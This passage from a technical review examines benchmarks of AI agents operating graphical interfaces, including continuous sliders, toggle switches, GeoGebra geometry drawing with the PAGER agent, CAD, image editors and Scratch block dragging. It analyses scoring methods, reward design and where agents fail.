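| Box only | 26.1 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| Description and box | 29.8 | 27.2 | 15.4 |

The description barely helped, so the agent probably knew which control to operate. The box helped a lot, and Ji and colleagues conclude that a large part of the failures occur because the agent locates the operating region poorly.

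However, a box around the 77.7% mark helps the model see the control and also gives it the position that corresponds to the value, so the experiment can't distinguish a wrong calculation from a badly placed point. Since Gemini improved with its own hints, it must have been able to produce better locations than it gave as an agent. The assistant's prompt may have helped, because it names the target state and calls for a box around the part to operate instead of a first point of contact.

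The abstract reports an average gain of 14.9 points for Gemini. This seems to be the mean of two results, a gain of 14.1 points with Gemini's hints and 15.7 with GPT-4o's. OS-Atlas gained less, 8.7 points with Gemini's hints and 4.4 with GPT-4o's. The first version of *FineState-Bench* (2025) attributed the 14.9 points to "ideal visual localization", but the hints were a model's guesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent would do with perfect locations. Even with the hints, Gemini failed more than 70% of the time on every platform.

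### Annotated outcomes

SR@Int and ES-SR@Int are identical for six of the eight models and nearly identical for the other two. Ji and colleagues infer that an agent usually reaches the exact state if it hits the right part. But the screenshots are static and no one ran the actions. The paper describes the resulting state as "recorded/annotated".

UGround's results on web pages suggest that the state check had little or no effect. Its ES-SR@Loc was 62.0% and its ES-SR@Int was 32.8%. Both rates require the control to reach its goal, so at least 62.0% of the controls counted as correctly set, even though UGround hit the right part in only 32.8% of cases. A few controls might still reach the goal after a miss, such as a switch that also responds to a click on its label, but hardly 29% of them. The annotated state was probably the goal itself, whatever the agent did. In that case, the near-equality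 of the two rates follows from the annotation, and an agent that would set the volume to 74% instead of 77.7% still passes.

The boxes are imprecise too. When two annotators independently labelled 200 cases, the median overlap between their boxes for the part that matters was 68%. Two boxes of equal size overlap by that much when one is shifted sideways by 19% of its width, which is 8 pixels for the volume slider's box. Some instructions are also hard to follow. In one example in Ji and colleagues' paper, the agent has to turn a knob "from left to right to right to right 105 degrees".

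FineState-Bench also tests state-dependence only lightly. The default prompt states the current setting, so the agent doesn't have to read it from the screen. Since only the release point of a drag counts, an agent can also succeed on a slider without knowing exactly where the handle is. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can turn a requested value into a position on the screen. Its results are good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 were worse at this than at locating the control, but its percentages don't reliably show how often they would set a real control correctly.

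### Controls that respond

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used working web pages instead. Its 2,910 short tasks were built around 97 kinds of control from common software libraries, and a program checked each control's final state. Agents could see the effect of each action and had up to 20 steps to correct themselves. The models date from 2025 and early 2026. Among those that worked only from screenshots and coordinates, Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 85.4% of all tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 83.8%.

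Tasks with continuous-value controls were much harder than average. Across six models and four ways of operating the page, agents passed 86.3% of tasks with discrete choices, such as checkboxes and switches, but only 39.9% of tasks with range sliders, which have two handles. People needed an average of 1.9 steps for a range slider.

Agents also passed only 48.9% of tasks that involved choosing a start and an end date with times, but these tasks took people 10.5 steps. If steps were independent and agents could not correct mistakes, 93% accuracy per step would produce that pass rate. For range sliders, the same calculation gives only 62% per step. Agents may therefore fail with date pickers mostly because the tasks take many steps, and with sliders because each step is difficult.

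Guan and colleagues also let the agent refer to elements by identifiers from a text list of the page's contents, so that it didn't have to locate them visually. The pass rate for discrete choices rose from 79.0% with coordinates to 85.7% with identifiers, but for continuous controls it fell from 56.2% to 53.8%. Knowing which control to operate evidently isn't enough to set it correctly, although an identifier may also be a clumsy way to specify a drag.

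In one failed run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It chose the right meter among three and moved it from 15% to 28%, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each percentage point took up about one pixel. The model tried smaller and smaller movements until it ran out of steps. Guan and colleagues call this a "continuous calibration error" and assign 20.2% of 8,864 failed runs by five models to that category, more than to any other. That share is uncertain because their software labelled slider failures as calibration errors by default and changed the label only if the record of the run pointed to something else.

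In a separate set of 912 harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, passed 65.4% using screenshots and coordinates. Guan and colleagues note that their set-up displayed no mouse pointer and didn't use the companies' own computer-use tools, so the scores may be lower than they would be under normal conditions.

### Switches that are already right

An agent that ignores a switch's current state can leave it in the wrong one, even with a perfectly aimed click. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *See, Think, Act*, using screenshots from Android phones. They paired each switch, checkbox or toggle button with two instructions, one to turn the function on and one to turn it off. One instruction always required a click, and the other required the agent to report that the task was already complete. A click counted as correct if it fell inside the control or if its distance from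 the reference point was within 4% of the screen's extent. The test set had 8,184 cases, half of which required no change.

Agents of 2024 and 2025 had a strong tendency to click. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Change needed: chose to click | Change needed: hit the switch | Already right: stopped | Already right: clicked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 15.3 | 58.8 | 36.1 |
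| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96.2 | 53.9 | 79.0 | 20.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 64.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 48.3 |

GPT-5 got 37.1% of all cases right, whereas an agent that reported every task complete without looking at the screen would have scored 50%. When a change was needed, GPT-5's execution gap was 77 points. Part of this gap may be due to the prompt, which Wu, Mao and colleagues borrowed from UI-TARS. The gap would surely be smaller for the best models of late 2026, which rarely miss a target on ordinary screens.

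Better aim alone would make unnecessary clicks more harmful. When the switch was already set correctly, GPT-5 still clicked in 36.1% of cases but hit the switch in only 3.0% of cases, so most of these clicks missed. OS-Atlas had better aim and hit the switch in 28.7% of these cases. On a real phone, each of those hits would have made a correct setting wrong.

Wu, Mao and colleagues then tried several remedies. Adding a prompt to pay attention to the switch's state reduced GPT-5's unnecessary clicks from 36.1% to 15.0%, but also made it slightly less likely to click when it should. They also told the open models the switch's true state. Qwen2-VL-72B's unnecessary clicks fell from 20.7% to 7.7%, but OS-Atlas's fell only from 64.1% to 61.7% and UI-TARS's from 48.3% to 42.7%. Most of the unnecessary clicks by these two smaller agents therefore came from failing to conclude that there was nothing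 to do, rather than from misreading the switch.

The most effective remedy was training the agents to write down the current state, then the desired state, and to click only if the two differed. OS-Atlas's rate of unnecessary clicks fell from 64.1% to 3.5%, but its rate of hitting the target when a change was needed rose only from 52.1% to 63.0%. For UI-TARS, unnecessary clicks fell from 48.3% to 3.5% and hits rose from 54.9% to 59.2%. As with the crowded phone screens that Fan and colleagues tested, training improved the agents' choice of operation much more than their aim.

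The trained agents' scores may overstate their accuracy. Two models, Qwen2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, labelled the switches, and a manual check of 200 cases found that 91% of the labels for the current state were correct. The trained agents chose the labelled operation about 96% of the time. An agent that read every switch correctly would disagree with the wrong labels, so the trained agents probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes. Qwen2-VL-72B's own results in the table have a similar problem, because they partly measure its agreement with its own labels.

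In a small live test on an Android emulator, agents completed more tasks after training, but the gains varied widely. Of 20 tasks, such as turning on Bluetooth or turning off captions in YouTube, OS-Atlas completed 2 before training and 11 after. AgentCPM-GUI went from 4 to 8.5, with a half-finished task counted as half a point, and UI-TARS went only from 7 to 8. Only four tasks started with the setting already correct.

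Newer results suggest that the tendency to act persisted into 2026 and a prompt can reduce it considerably in stronger models. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, gave agents instructions that didn't fit the screen, such as clicking a red button when all visible buttons were blue. The correct response was to stop. GPT-5 did so in 1.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.5%. When a prompt told them to check first whether the instruction was feasible, the rates rose to 48.4% and 42.2%. GPT-5's success on ordinary tasks stayed at 76.2%, and Claude's fell from 69.7% to 67.2%. The scoring is strict, since an agent that scrolled down to look for a red button would be marked wrong. Impossible requests also differ from requests that are already fulfilled, so switches would still need a new test.

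Models can misread a control's state even when they don't have to find the control. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about screenshots in which the relevant element was already marked. The models generally knew what a control was for, but were less reliable about its state, such as whether a switch was on or a paragraph was selected.

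### Fields that already hold text

Text fields pose a similar problem. Suppose a quantity field contains 2 and the agent has to order 5. If it clicks the field and types 5, the field may contain 25 or 52, depending on where the cursor landed. A comparison with a reference action would mark both the operation and the text as correct, because the agent's only mistake was not deleting the 2. An agent that always deletes first would avoid this mistake, but it would erase an existing note when the user wanted to add a sentence to it.

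Developers use explicit rules to try to stop agents from leaving old text in a field when they enter a new value. The prompt in *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026), for example, requires the agent to select and delete any existing text first. The rule suggests that agents don't reliably do this on their own, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

The same prompt recommends trying to type a slider's value before dragging the handle. Where the program accepts typed values, the agent doesn't have to find 77.7% on the track. Even GPT-4o was good at typing in Lin and colleagues' test. The agent still has to clear the old number first and check that the program accepted the new one, since some forms reject a value without showing an error.

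## Drawing geometric figures on a canvas

An agent can see a slider's handle and ends, but a drawing canvas may be empty, so the agent has to work out where each point belongs before placing it. Wei and colleagues tested this with PAGE Bench, a set of 4,906 school geometry problems, most of them at grade 8 level or above. The agent draws the figures in GeoGebra, a program for constructing points, lines, circles and other shapes. In the same May 2026 paper, they present PAGER, an agent they trained for this kind of drawing.

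### From a problem to 46 actions

Wei and colleagues took the problems from public collections. A language model selected those that GeoGebra could draw, and people removed the unclear ones. A model then turned each problem into a list of construction steps, such as drawing a polygon with given corners or bisecting an angle, and chose coordinates where the problem didn't specify them. Software carried out the steps in a live copy of GeoGebra and recorded every screenshot and action.

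This produced 53,277 construction steps (the "tasks" of PAGE Bench) and 224,497 actions. A problem has about 11 tasks on average, with about 4.2 actions each, so an agent can succeed at many tasks without finishing a single figure.

There are only three operations:

| Operation | Use | Share of actions | When the parameters count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Choose a group of tools, then a tool | 47.7% | The click lands inside the box around the right item |
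| Paint | Place a point on the canvas | 40.3% | The point is within 5 pixels of the reference point |
| Type | Enter text | 12.0% | The text matches, ignoring capitals |

To place a point, the agent has to convert its coordinates into pixels. If a canvas W pixels wide and H pixels high shows the range from x_min to x_max and from y_min to y_max, the point (x, y) belongs at

pixel x = W · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

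pixel y = H · (y_max − y) / (y_max − y_min).

The second line starts from y_max because vertical pixel coordinates increase from the top of the screen down. If a 1280 by 720 pixel canvas shows x from −16 to 16 and y from −9 to 9, one unit is 40 pixels long and the 5-pixel tolerance is an eighth of a unit. If the agent zooms in until a unit is 80 pixels long, the same 5 pixels are a sixteenth of a unit.

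### One misplaced corner

One of the problems describes a rectangle ABCD whose diagonals meet at O, with AB = 2 and angle AOB = 60°, and asks the pupil to find BC. A rectangle's diagonals are equal and bisect each other, so OA = OB. Since the angle between them is 60°, triangle AOB is equilateral. Each half-diagonal is therefore 2 and each diagonal is 4, so BC = √(4² − 2²), or about 3.46. An agent could place the corners at A (0, 0), B (2, 0), C (2, 3.46) and D (0, 3.46).

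Now let C land 8 pixels too far to the right, at (2.2, 3.46), with 40 pixels to the unit:

| Part of the figure | Intended | With C misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Side CD | 2 | 2.2 |
| Angle at B | 90° | 93.3° |
| Angle at C | 90° | 86.7° |
| Diagonal AC | 4 | 4.10 |
| Intersection O | (1, 1.73) | (1.05, 1.65) |
| Angle AOB | 60° | 62.4° |

Three corners are exact, but the figure is no longer a rectangle and the angle given in the problem is wrong.

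Wei and colleagues describe this process with an approximate formula:

next error ≈ J · (present error) + B · (error in the new action).

The matrix J describes how strongly errors in earlier objects affect later ones, and the matrix B describes how an error in the new action's values changes the canvas. Errors can shrink or grow as they carry over to later objects. In the rectangle, O moves about 3.8 pixels when C moves 8. But if an agent draws a line through two points 40 pixels apart and the second is 8 pixels off to the side, the line is 80 pixels off at a distance of 400 pixels from the first point.

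GeoGebra's tools for perpendiculars, parallels and midpoints offer some protection against imprecise coordinates. An agent that constructs BC as a perpendicular to AB gets an exact right angle at B even if B is in the wrong place, though the lengths may still be wrong.

In the test, PAGER drew a consistent rectangle with small numerical deviations. Gemini 3.1 Pro misplaced early corners, then drew long segments that broke the shape. GPT-5.4 distorted the quadrilateral, added extra elements and left out a diagonal. The missing diagonal is a planning error rather than an imprecise stroke, even though Wei and colleagues chose this example to illustrate unstable pixel values.

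### Operations, steps and tasks

The table gives results, in percentages, for the strongest general models in the test, which date from early 2026, and for three others. InfiGUI-R1-3B had the highest step success of the five agents built specifically to operate screens, and Qwen3-VL-8B is the open model from which PAGER was trained. The last column shows the task success we would expect from each model's step success if tasks had 4.2 actions each and errors were independent.

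| Model | Operation accuracy | Step success | Task success | Task success with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.85 | 36.38 | 1.11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.04 | 31.41 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.95 | 51.07 | 4.90 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.18 | 66.66 | 5.82 | 18 |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 44.81 | 16.18 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.03 | 9.38 | 0.25 | 0 |
| PAGER | 82.62 | 62.20 | 23.78 | 14 |

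The execution gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57 for GPT-5.4. Gemini and PAGER had similar gaps of 23 and 20 points, but PAGER's task success was about four times Gemini's.

Wei and colleagues conclude that strong general models often understand the intended operation but can't supply the continuous values it needs. But operation accuracy is weak evidence of understanding when there are only three operations. An agent that always answered "click" would be right about 48% of the time, and eight of the 16 models compared with PAGER scored between 44% and 53%. The order of operations is also predictable, since most tasks begin with menu clicks and continue with points on the canvas. An agent that picks the circle tool instead of the segment tool still gets credit for the operation, because both are clicks.

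Gemini's scores are consistent with tasks that combine easy menu clicks with harder placements on the canvas. Clicks and typing make up 59.7% of all actions, so a model that got all of them right but missed every canvas point would score about 60% on steps and close to zero on tasks. If Gemini got all its clicks and typing right, it must have hit about 17% of its canvas points to reach its step score of 66.66%. A task contains 1.7 such points on average, which would give a task score of about 5% (0.17 to the power of 1.7), close to the 5.82% that Wei and colleagues measured. This is an inference from the totals, since the main results don't separate the three operations.

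Imprecise placement on the canvas doesn't fully explain the low scores of Claude and GPT-5.4. Their step success is far below 60%, so they must also have failed at many menu clicks or text entries. Even if they missed every point on the canvas, Claude still got roughly 39% of its menu clicks and text entries wrong, and GPT-5.4 got 47% wrong. A menu item is a region target, and GPT-5.4's successors hit most region targets in professional software. The models may have chosen the wrong tools, or they may have given coordinates on a different scale than the scoring expected.

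PAGER's errors were more clustered within tasks than Gemini's. In the tasks each model failed, PAGER got 50% of steps right on average, compared with Gemini's 65%. PAGER tended either to complete a task or to make several errors in it, so it finished more tasks than it would have if its errors were independent. One possible reason is its lower operation accuracy, since a single wrong or unnecessary action may misalign every later step with the reference.

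If a figure takes 11 tasks, each with an independent 23.78% chance of success, even PAGER would match the complete reference construction less than once in a million attempts.

### How PAGER learned to place points

PAGER divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner works out which objects depend on which and orders the tasks so that every object comes after those it needs. For the rectangle, the corners must come before the diagonals, and the diagonals before O. The executor receives the problem, the current task, a screenshot and the list of earlier actions, and produces the next action.

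Wei and colleagues trained the executor in two stages. The first was supervised tuning, in which it learned to predict the reference action at each step from screenshots of the reference constructions. Every earlier action in those constructions was correct, so this stage did not prepare the executor to work on a canvas that contains its own mistakes, as it does in use. The second stage was therefore reinforcement learning, in which the executor acted on its own canvas and received a reward.

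For a single action, the reward is

r = λₐ + λₚ · exp(−δ/σ) if the operation is right, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here λₐ is the credit for the operation, λₚ is the largest possible credit for the parameters, δ is the size of the parameter error, and σ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λₐ and λₚ are 1 and σ is 5 pixels, an exact placement scores 2, while an error of 5 pixels reduces the score to 1.37 and an error of 20 pixels reduces it to 1.02. A wrong operation scores 0, even if its coordinates are accurate. The reward for a whole attempt is the average over its actions plus a bonus that depends on how closely the finished figure resembles the reference. A further term discourages the model from drifting too far from what it learned in supervised tuning.

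Tang and colleagues had already used a bell curve to reward near misses on buttons. *UI-AGILE* (2025) used a similar curve to train models to click near a button's centre rather than its edge, and *GUI-AC* (2026) also uses bell-shaped rewards. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, which suits buttons because small errors don't matter on a button. PAGER's curve is steepest at the target point. With a spread of 5 pixels, improving from 2 pixels off to 1 pixel off adds 0.15 to PAGER's parameter credit, but would add only 0.06 under a bell curve.

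Wei and colleagues trained versions without one of the reward's two parts to see which part mattered. All values in the table are percentages except those in the last column, which are scores out of 100 for the finished drawing.

| Training | Operation accuracy | Step success | Task success | Finished figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 75.14 | 47.91 | 4.48 | 16.32 |
| Plus reward without parameter credit | 74.72 | 52.40 | 5.62 | 13.53 |
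| Plus reward without operation credit | 78.77 | 58.70 | 15.90 | 13.97 |
| Plus full reward | 82.62 | 62.20 | 23.78 | 17.79 |

Supervised tuning produced most of the single-step gain over the untrained model's 9.38%, and the parameter reward then produced most of the gain in tasks. Rewarding only the operation didn't improve operation accuracy. Training without the operation reward (λₐ) improved it by almost 4 points, probably because the model earns parameter credit only when the operation is correct. That version therefore still rewards choosing the right operation, so the experiment doesn't fully separate this skill from setting the parameters.

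### Better figures or a closer match?

Task success measures how closely an agent follows one reference construction, although there is usually more than one way to draw a figure. The scoring compares each action with the reference action at the same step. An agent that draws the segment AB from B to A therefore misses both points, even though the segment is the same. If a problem asks for a square of side 2 without fixing its position, a correct square drawn somewhere other than the reference square also fails, unless the agent's instructions specify the coordinates.

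The rule also penalizes an agent for adapting to an earlier mistake. If C is 8 pixels off, an agent that draws the diagonal from A to the misplaced corner keeps its figure connected but gets a second error. If it aims at the spot where C should have been, the action counts as correct, but the diagonal may miss the corner. Wei and colleagues avoided some of these problems during training by comparing each action with a set of acceptable ones, but the test uses only the reference.

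Unlike the general models, PAGER was trained on 4,443 problems produced by the same process as the 463 test problems. This gave it an advantage, because it could learn the usual order of actions and habits such as preferring whole-number coordinates. The comparison therefore shows how much specialised training helps, but not how the general models would do with the same examples.

The references may also contain errors. A language model checked each recorded construction and gave it three scores from 1 to 5, and a total of 9 was enough to keep it. A construction could therefore be kept with a score of 3 for resemblance to the original image, which means "partially consistent but with obvious missing parts or deviations".

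Wei and colleagues also gave the finished figures four scores. One compares the points and construction commands with the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the other three, for completeness, visual similarity and geometric correctness. Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model, received considerable credit despite doing almost everything wrong.

| Measure (out of 100) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | PAGER, supervised tuning only | PAGER | Kimi-VL-A3B |
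|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | 66.66 | 47.91 | 62.20 | 0.57 |
| Match with reference construction | 20.97 | 27.70 | 28.88 | 1.70 |
| Completeness | 14.17 | 11.24 | 15.30 | 7.12 |
| Visual similarity | 7.63 | 5.69 | 7.05 | 1.24 |
| Geometric correctness | 21.21 | 17.48 | 15.63 | 14.05 |
| Finished figure, weighted average | 16.31 | 16.32 | 17.79 | 5.70 |

PAGER's lead over Gemini shrinks to 1.5 points here, and it comes from the comparison with the reference construction. On the three judged scores alone, with the same relative weights, Gemini would lead by 14.3 to 13.0. The judge was a Google model, so its scores may be biased toward Gemini. But the gain was similarly modest when it scored two versions of the same agent, PAGER with and without reinforcement learning. The training raised task success from 4.48% to 23.78%, but it improved the finished figures by only 1.5 points and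 lowered their geometric correctness.

The judged scores are crude, since Kimi-VL got 14.05 for geometric correctness with almost no correct actions. Human ratings are more favourable to PAGER. Wei and colleagues report that people rated its figures well above those of the other models, and that these ratings correlated with the automatic scores at r = 0.94. One model far ahead of a tight cluster can produce such a correlation, so it doesn't confirm the smaller differences between models. PAGER has clearly narrowed the gap between choosing an action and carrying it out in GeoGebra. Wei and colleagues call the gap closed, but 17.79 out of 100 for the finished figure is too low to support that.

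### Writing coordinates instead of placing points

GeoGebra also accepts typed commands, so a model doesn't have to find a pixel. *GGBench* (2025) prompts models to write such commands. Its example is the incircle of a triangle, the circle inside it that touches all three sides. The commands place the corners at exact coordinates, construct two angle bisectors and let GeoGebra compute their intersection I. The abridged example then draws a circle centered on I that passes through the corner A. The figure is wrong even though every point is exact, because an incircle never passes through a corner.

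In *GeoBuildBench*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2026) found similar failures when models wrote programs for 489 textbook-style geometry problems. The models had reasonable success rates, but they often invented structures, left out objects or violated the given constraints, and made limited use of feedback to correct themselves. Perfect aim would therefore not eliminate all the failures in PAGE Bench.

An agent that edits a diagram's file can rely on the file format to keep blocks connected. *One Figure, Every Canvas* (2026) describes agents that rearrange flowcharts by editing files for the diagram editor draw.io. Each connector records which two blocks it joins, so it follows when a block moves. If the lines weren't attached to blocks, an agent using a mouse might have to check every line end after each move. In *SAGE*, Sivertsen, Singh and Davis (2026) likewise turn a diagram into a graph of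 objects and connections before editing it, and repair common errors in the resulting file. *CanvasObs* (2026) keeps the canvas but gives the agent a list of objects, including the positions of those outside the visible area. This improved the agent's selection of objects.

A strong recent model that draws with code gains little from seeing the canvas. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to draw 200 images by writing JavaScript. Another model checked each image against a list of questions about objects, counts, positions and text. The drawings satisfied 85.6% of the questions when GPT-6 Astra could see its work and 83.0% when it could not. In one run, GPT-6 Astra measured the width of a headline in two fonts before drawing it, whereas a mouse user can only estimate the width by eye.

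Zhou, Ban and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra draw with a mouse in JS Paint, a simple browser-based painting program. They reduced each picture to a 16-by-16 grid of grey squares and compared the grids. The mouse drawings resembled drawings made with code (correlation 0.56) almost as much as drawings from different coding methods resembled each other (0.60). The model can thus lay out a picture sensibly with a mouse, but the grid is too coarse to show whether it can hit a point within 5 pixels.

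### Computer-aided design

Computer-aided design (CAD) requires even more exact figures than school geometry, so it should be hard for an imprecise agent. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source design program. Each task is a complete assignment, such as modelling a part or assembling a mechanism, and counts as completed only if the saved file passes every check. One human expert completed 87.0% of the tasks. The best agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, completed 17.5% and 16.0%.

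Very few of their failures look like small slips of the mouse. Each row gives a percentage of all 200 tasks.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Nothing saved | 37.5 | 50.5 |
| Wrong document structure | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Geometry close but out of tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Geometry incorrect | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Construction process wrong | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Geometry and process both wrong | 2.0 | 3.0 |
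| Diagnosis unavailable | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A likely reason for the zeros is that CAD users type dimensions and set constraints. A typed length of 20 millimetres is exact even if the first sketch was crude, so a value tends to be right or plainly wrong.

But these categories describe the saved file, and Dong and colleagues deliberately don't try to explain why individual clicks missed. In one run, an agent clicked mostly on two nearby spots in a file dialog and never opened the file it needed. It may have missed by only a few pixels, but the run would appear in the statistics as a missing file. Poor aim may therefore have caused some of the failures in the largest category.

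A test without the mouse suggests that imprecise mouse control isn't the main obstacle. Dong and colleagues gave the models 50 of the tasks with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight (16%) and GPT-5.4 completed seven (14%), about the same rates as with the graphical interface. The command line also created a problem, because the models built parts with scripts whose results engineers couldn't edit step by step.

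Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran the same tasks on screen and with commands in more programs. On CAD and 3D tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 61.2% with commands and 46.9% on screen, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 36.7% with commands and 59.2% on screen. On visual design tasks in GIMP, Krita and draw.io, the two methods differed by about 4 points or less for each of the three models tested both ways. The available commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks across the whole benchmark, so the comparison understates how much an agent might gain from avoiding the mouse.

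### Image editors: entering a value and choosing it

Photo editing poses a different difficulty because the right value often depends on how the result looks. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this judgement from entering values. Its 500 tasks use the photo developers darktable and RawTherapee, the image editor GIMP, the vector editor Inkscape and the 3D program Blender. Each task has a starting image and a target image that the researchers produced with known settings. The agent receives either the tools and their values, the tools and the target image, or only the target image.

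An edit passes if it removes at least three quarters of the colour difference between start and target and the remaining difference is no more than 4 on a standard scale. If the two images are 10 apart at first, the result must come within 2.5 of the target. Applying the correct settings at half strength always fails. These are the pass rates of four models that worked through the graphical interface, in percent:

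| Model | Tools and values given | Only tools given | Only target given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 32.7 | 17.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Holo4-27B | 52.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the second half of 2026, can almost always enter a known value correctly in professional software. Almost all of its loss comes from choosing the value. This result doesn't apply directly to GeoGebra, because many settings in professional software accept typed numbers and a point on a canvas may not.

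The agents did better when they were given statistics on how the target differed from the starting image than when they had to see the difference themselves. On a subset of the tasks, Yang and colleagues found that adding these statistics raised Opus 5.5's pass rate from 10.4% with only the tools to 30.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 28.0% to 39.2%. Adding manuals made no significant difference.

Checking the result would help too, but agents seldom do it well. In *Paint What You See* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 25 models copied pictures one brush stroke at a time, with the updated canvas in view. Each stroke required 13 numbers for its path, width, opacity and colour. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.535 for similarity, barely above the 0.534 for a canvas filled with the picture's average colour. A blank canvas scored 0.446, and only three of the 24 general-purpose models scored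 higher. A specialised painting program reached 0.665 with a comparable number of strokes, so the task was feasible. GPT-5.5 reached 0.499, then painted over its own progress and finished at 0.426. The models saw only the reference picture and the current canvas, with no record of their earlier strokes, which must have made steady improvement harder.

In GoldiBench, the stronger models instead stopped too soon. When they wrote settings as a program, they could view up to four results and revise after each. Given only the tools, Opus 5.5 accepted its first attempt in 99.8% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in all of them. Yang and colleagues then required all four rounds. Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 13.4% to 29.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 19.0% to 50.4%, though the only new information they received was the view of their own results.

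## Building programs by dragging blocks

In Scratch, children build a program by stacking blocks, one for each instruction. Zhang and colleagues used Scratch in their benchmark, ScratchWorld, which appeared in February 2026, and found that agents built on models from 2025 usually failed at dragging blocks. This should be easier than drawing, because a block released close enough to a matching connection snaps into place, while a point on a drawing canvas stays wherever the agent puts it, even if it is 8 pixels off.

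### The same tasks with commands and with a mouse

ScratchWorld has 83 tasks. Agents create 20 small projects from nothing, repair 20 broken ones, extend 18 working ones and complete 25 calculations, such as sorting five numbers. In one creation task, a score must go up by one whenever the user clicks a balloon, and the balloon must then jump to a random position. A test program runs the finished project, clicks the balloon three times, and checks the score and the balloon's movement. A task counts as a success only if the project passes every check. Agents may arrange the blocks in any way that works, so ScratchWorld, unlike PAGE Bench, doesn't penalise unusual solutions.

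Agents attempt each task in two modes. In the mouse mode, which Zhang and colleagues call "primitive", the agent receives a 1280 by 720 pixel screenshot and a numbered list of the blocks, fields and buttons in it, with their positions and sizes. The agent can click, drag, scroll, type and press keys. It specifies each end of a drag with either coordinates or a number from the list.

In the command mode, called "composite", the agent gets no screenshot. It reads the program as text, with each block numbered, and edits it with commands. To put a "move" block below a "go to" block, it adds the "move" block, then calls connect_blocks with the two blocks' numbers and the placement "stack_after", chosen from a short list. The software then connects the blocks.

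The table shows how many of the 83 tasks each model completed. The workflow memory and Agent S2 are additions to the basic agent, and Zhang and colleagues tested Agent S2 only with the mouse.

| Model | Commands | Commands, with workflow memory | Mouse | Mouse, with workflow memory | Mouse, with Agent S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 53 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 55 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
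| GPT-5 | 52 | 54 | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues compare the best result in each mode, 78.31% with commands and 14.46% with the mouse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved both, but it had the workflow memory only for the mouse result. With the same memory setting in both modes, Claude still completed far fewer tasks with the mouse, falling from 65 to 7 without the memory and from 53 to 12 with it.

With the mouse, the basic agents succeeded only at creating and repairing projects. Eight of GPT-5's 11 successes were repairs, which often require changing only a value or a few blocks. No agent completed an extension task with the mouse, and only Claude with the workflow memory completed a calculation. The calculations are the longest tasks, requiring agents to add 17 blocks on average, compared with about 9 changed blocks per task across the benchmark. They were also the hardest with commands,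 where GPT-5 solved 11 of the 25 and Claude 17, so some of the failures come from failing to work out the program.

### Single drags

To test whether task length was to blame, Zhang and colleagues made 60 tasks that each need only one drag. In half, the agent stacks one block above or below another. In the other half, it inserts a block into an opening, such as a variable into a number field or an instruction into an "if" block. The operation is always a drag, so the score depends only on the parameters. Each model worked from a screenshot and had three tries per task.

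GPT-5 succeeded on the first try in 14 of the 60 tasks (23.33%). When Zhang and colleagues gave it a correct starting point, it succeeded in 16 (26.67%). When they instead gave it written rules about where to hold and release blocks, it succeeded in 19 (31.67%). They conclude that the main difficulty is finding where to drop the block, since GPT-5 chose a correct drop point only 30% of the time even when it had the correct starting point.

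That conclusion fits stacking better than insertion. The next table gives successful attempts out of 90 (30 tasks, three tries each), calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Stacking: no help | Stacking: start given | Stacking: rules given | Insertion: no help | Insertion: start given | Insertion: rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 9 | 26 | 24 | 45 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15 | 11 | 20 | 30 | 47 | 31 |
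| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 21 |

The correct start greatly improved insertion for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, which often failed at that task because they picked up the block in the wrong place. It did not improve stacking, where the two models usually picked up the block correctly and released it in the wrong place. The rules improved stacking but not insertion.

UI-TARS had a more basic problem. Even when given the correct starting point, it used a valid one in only 57% of attempts.

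### The drop point depends on the grip

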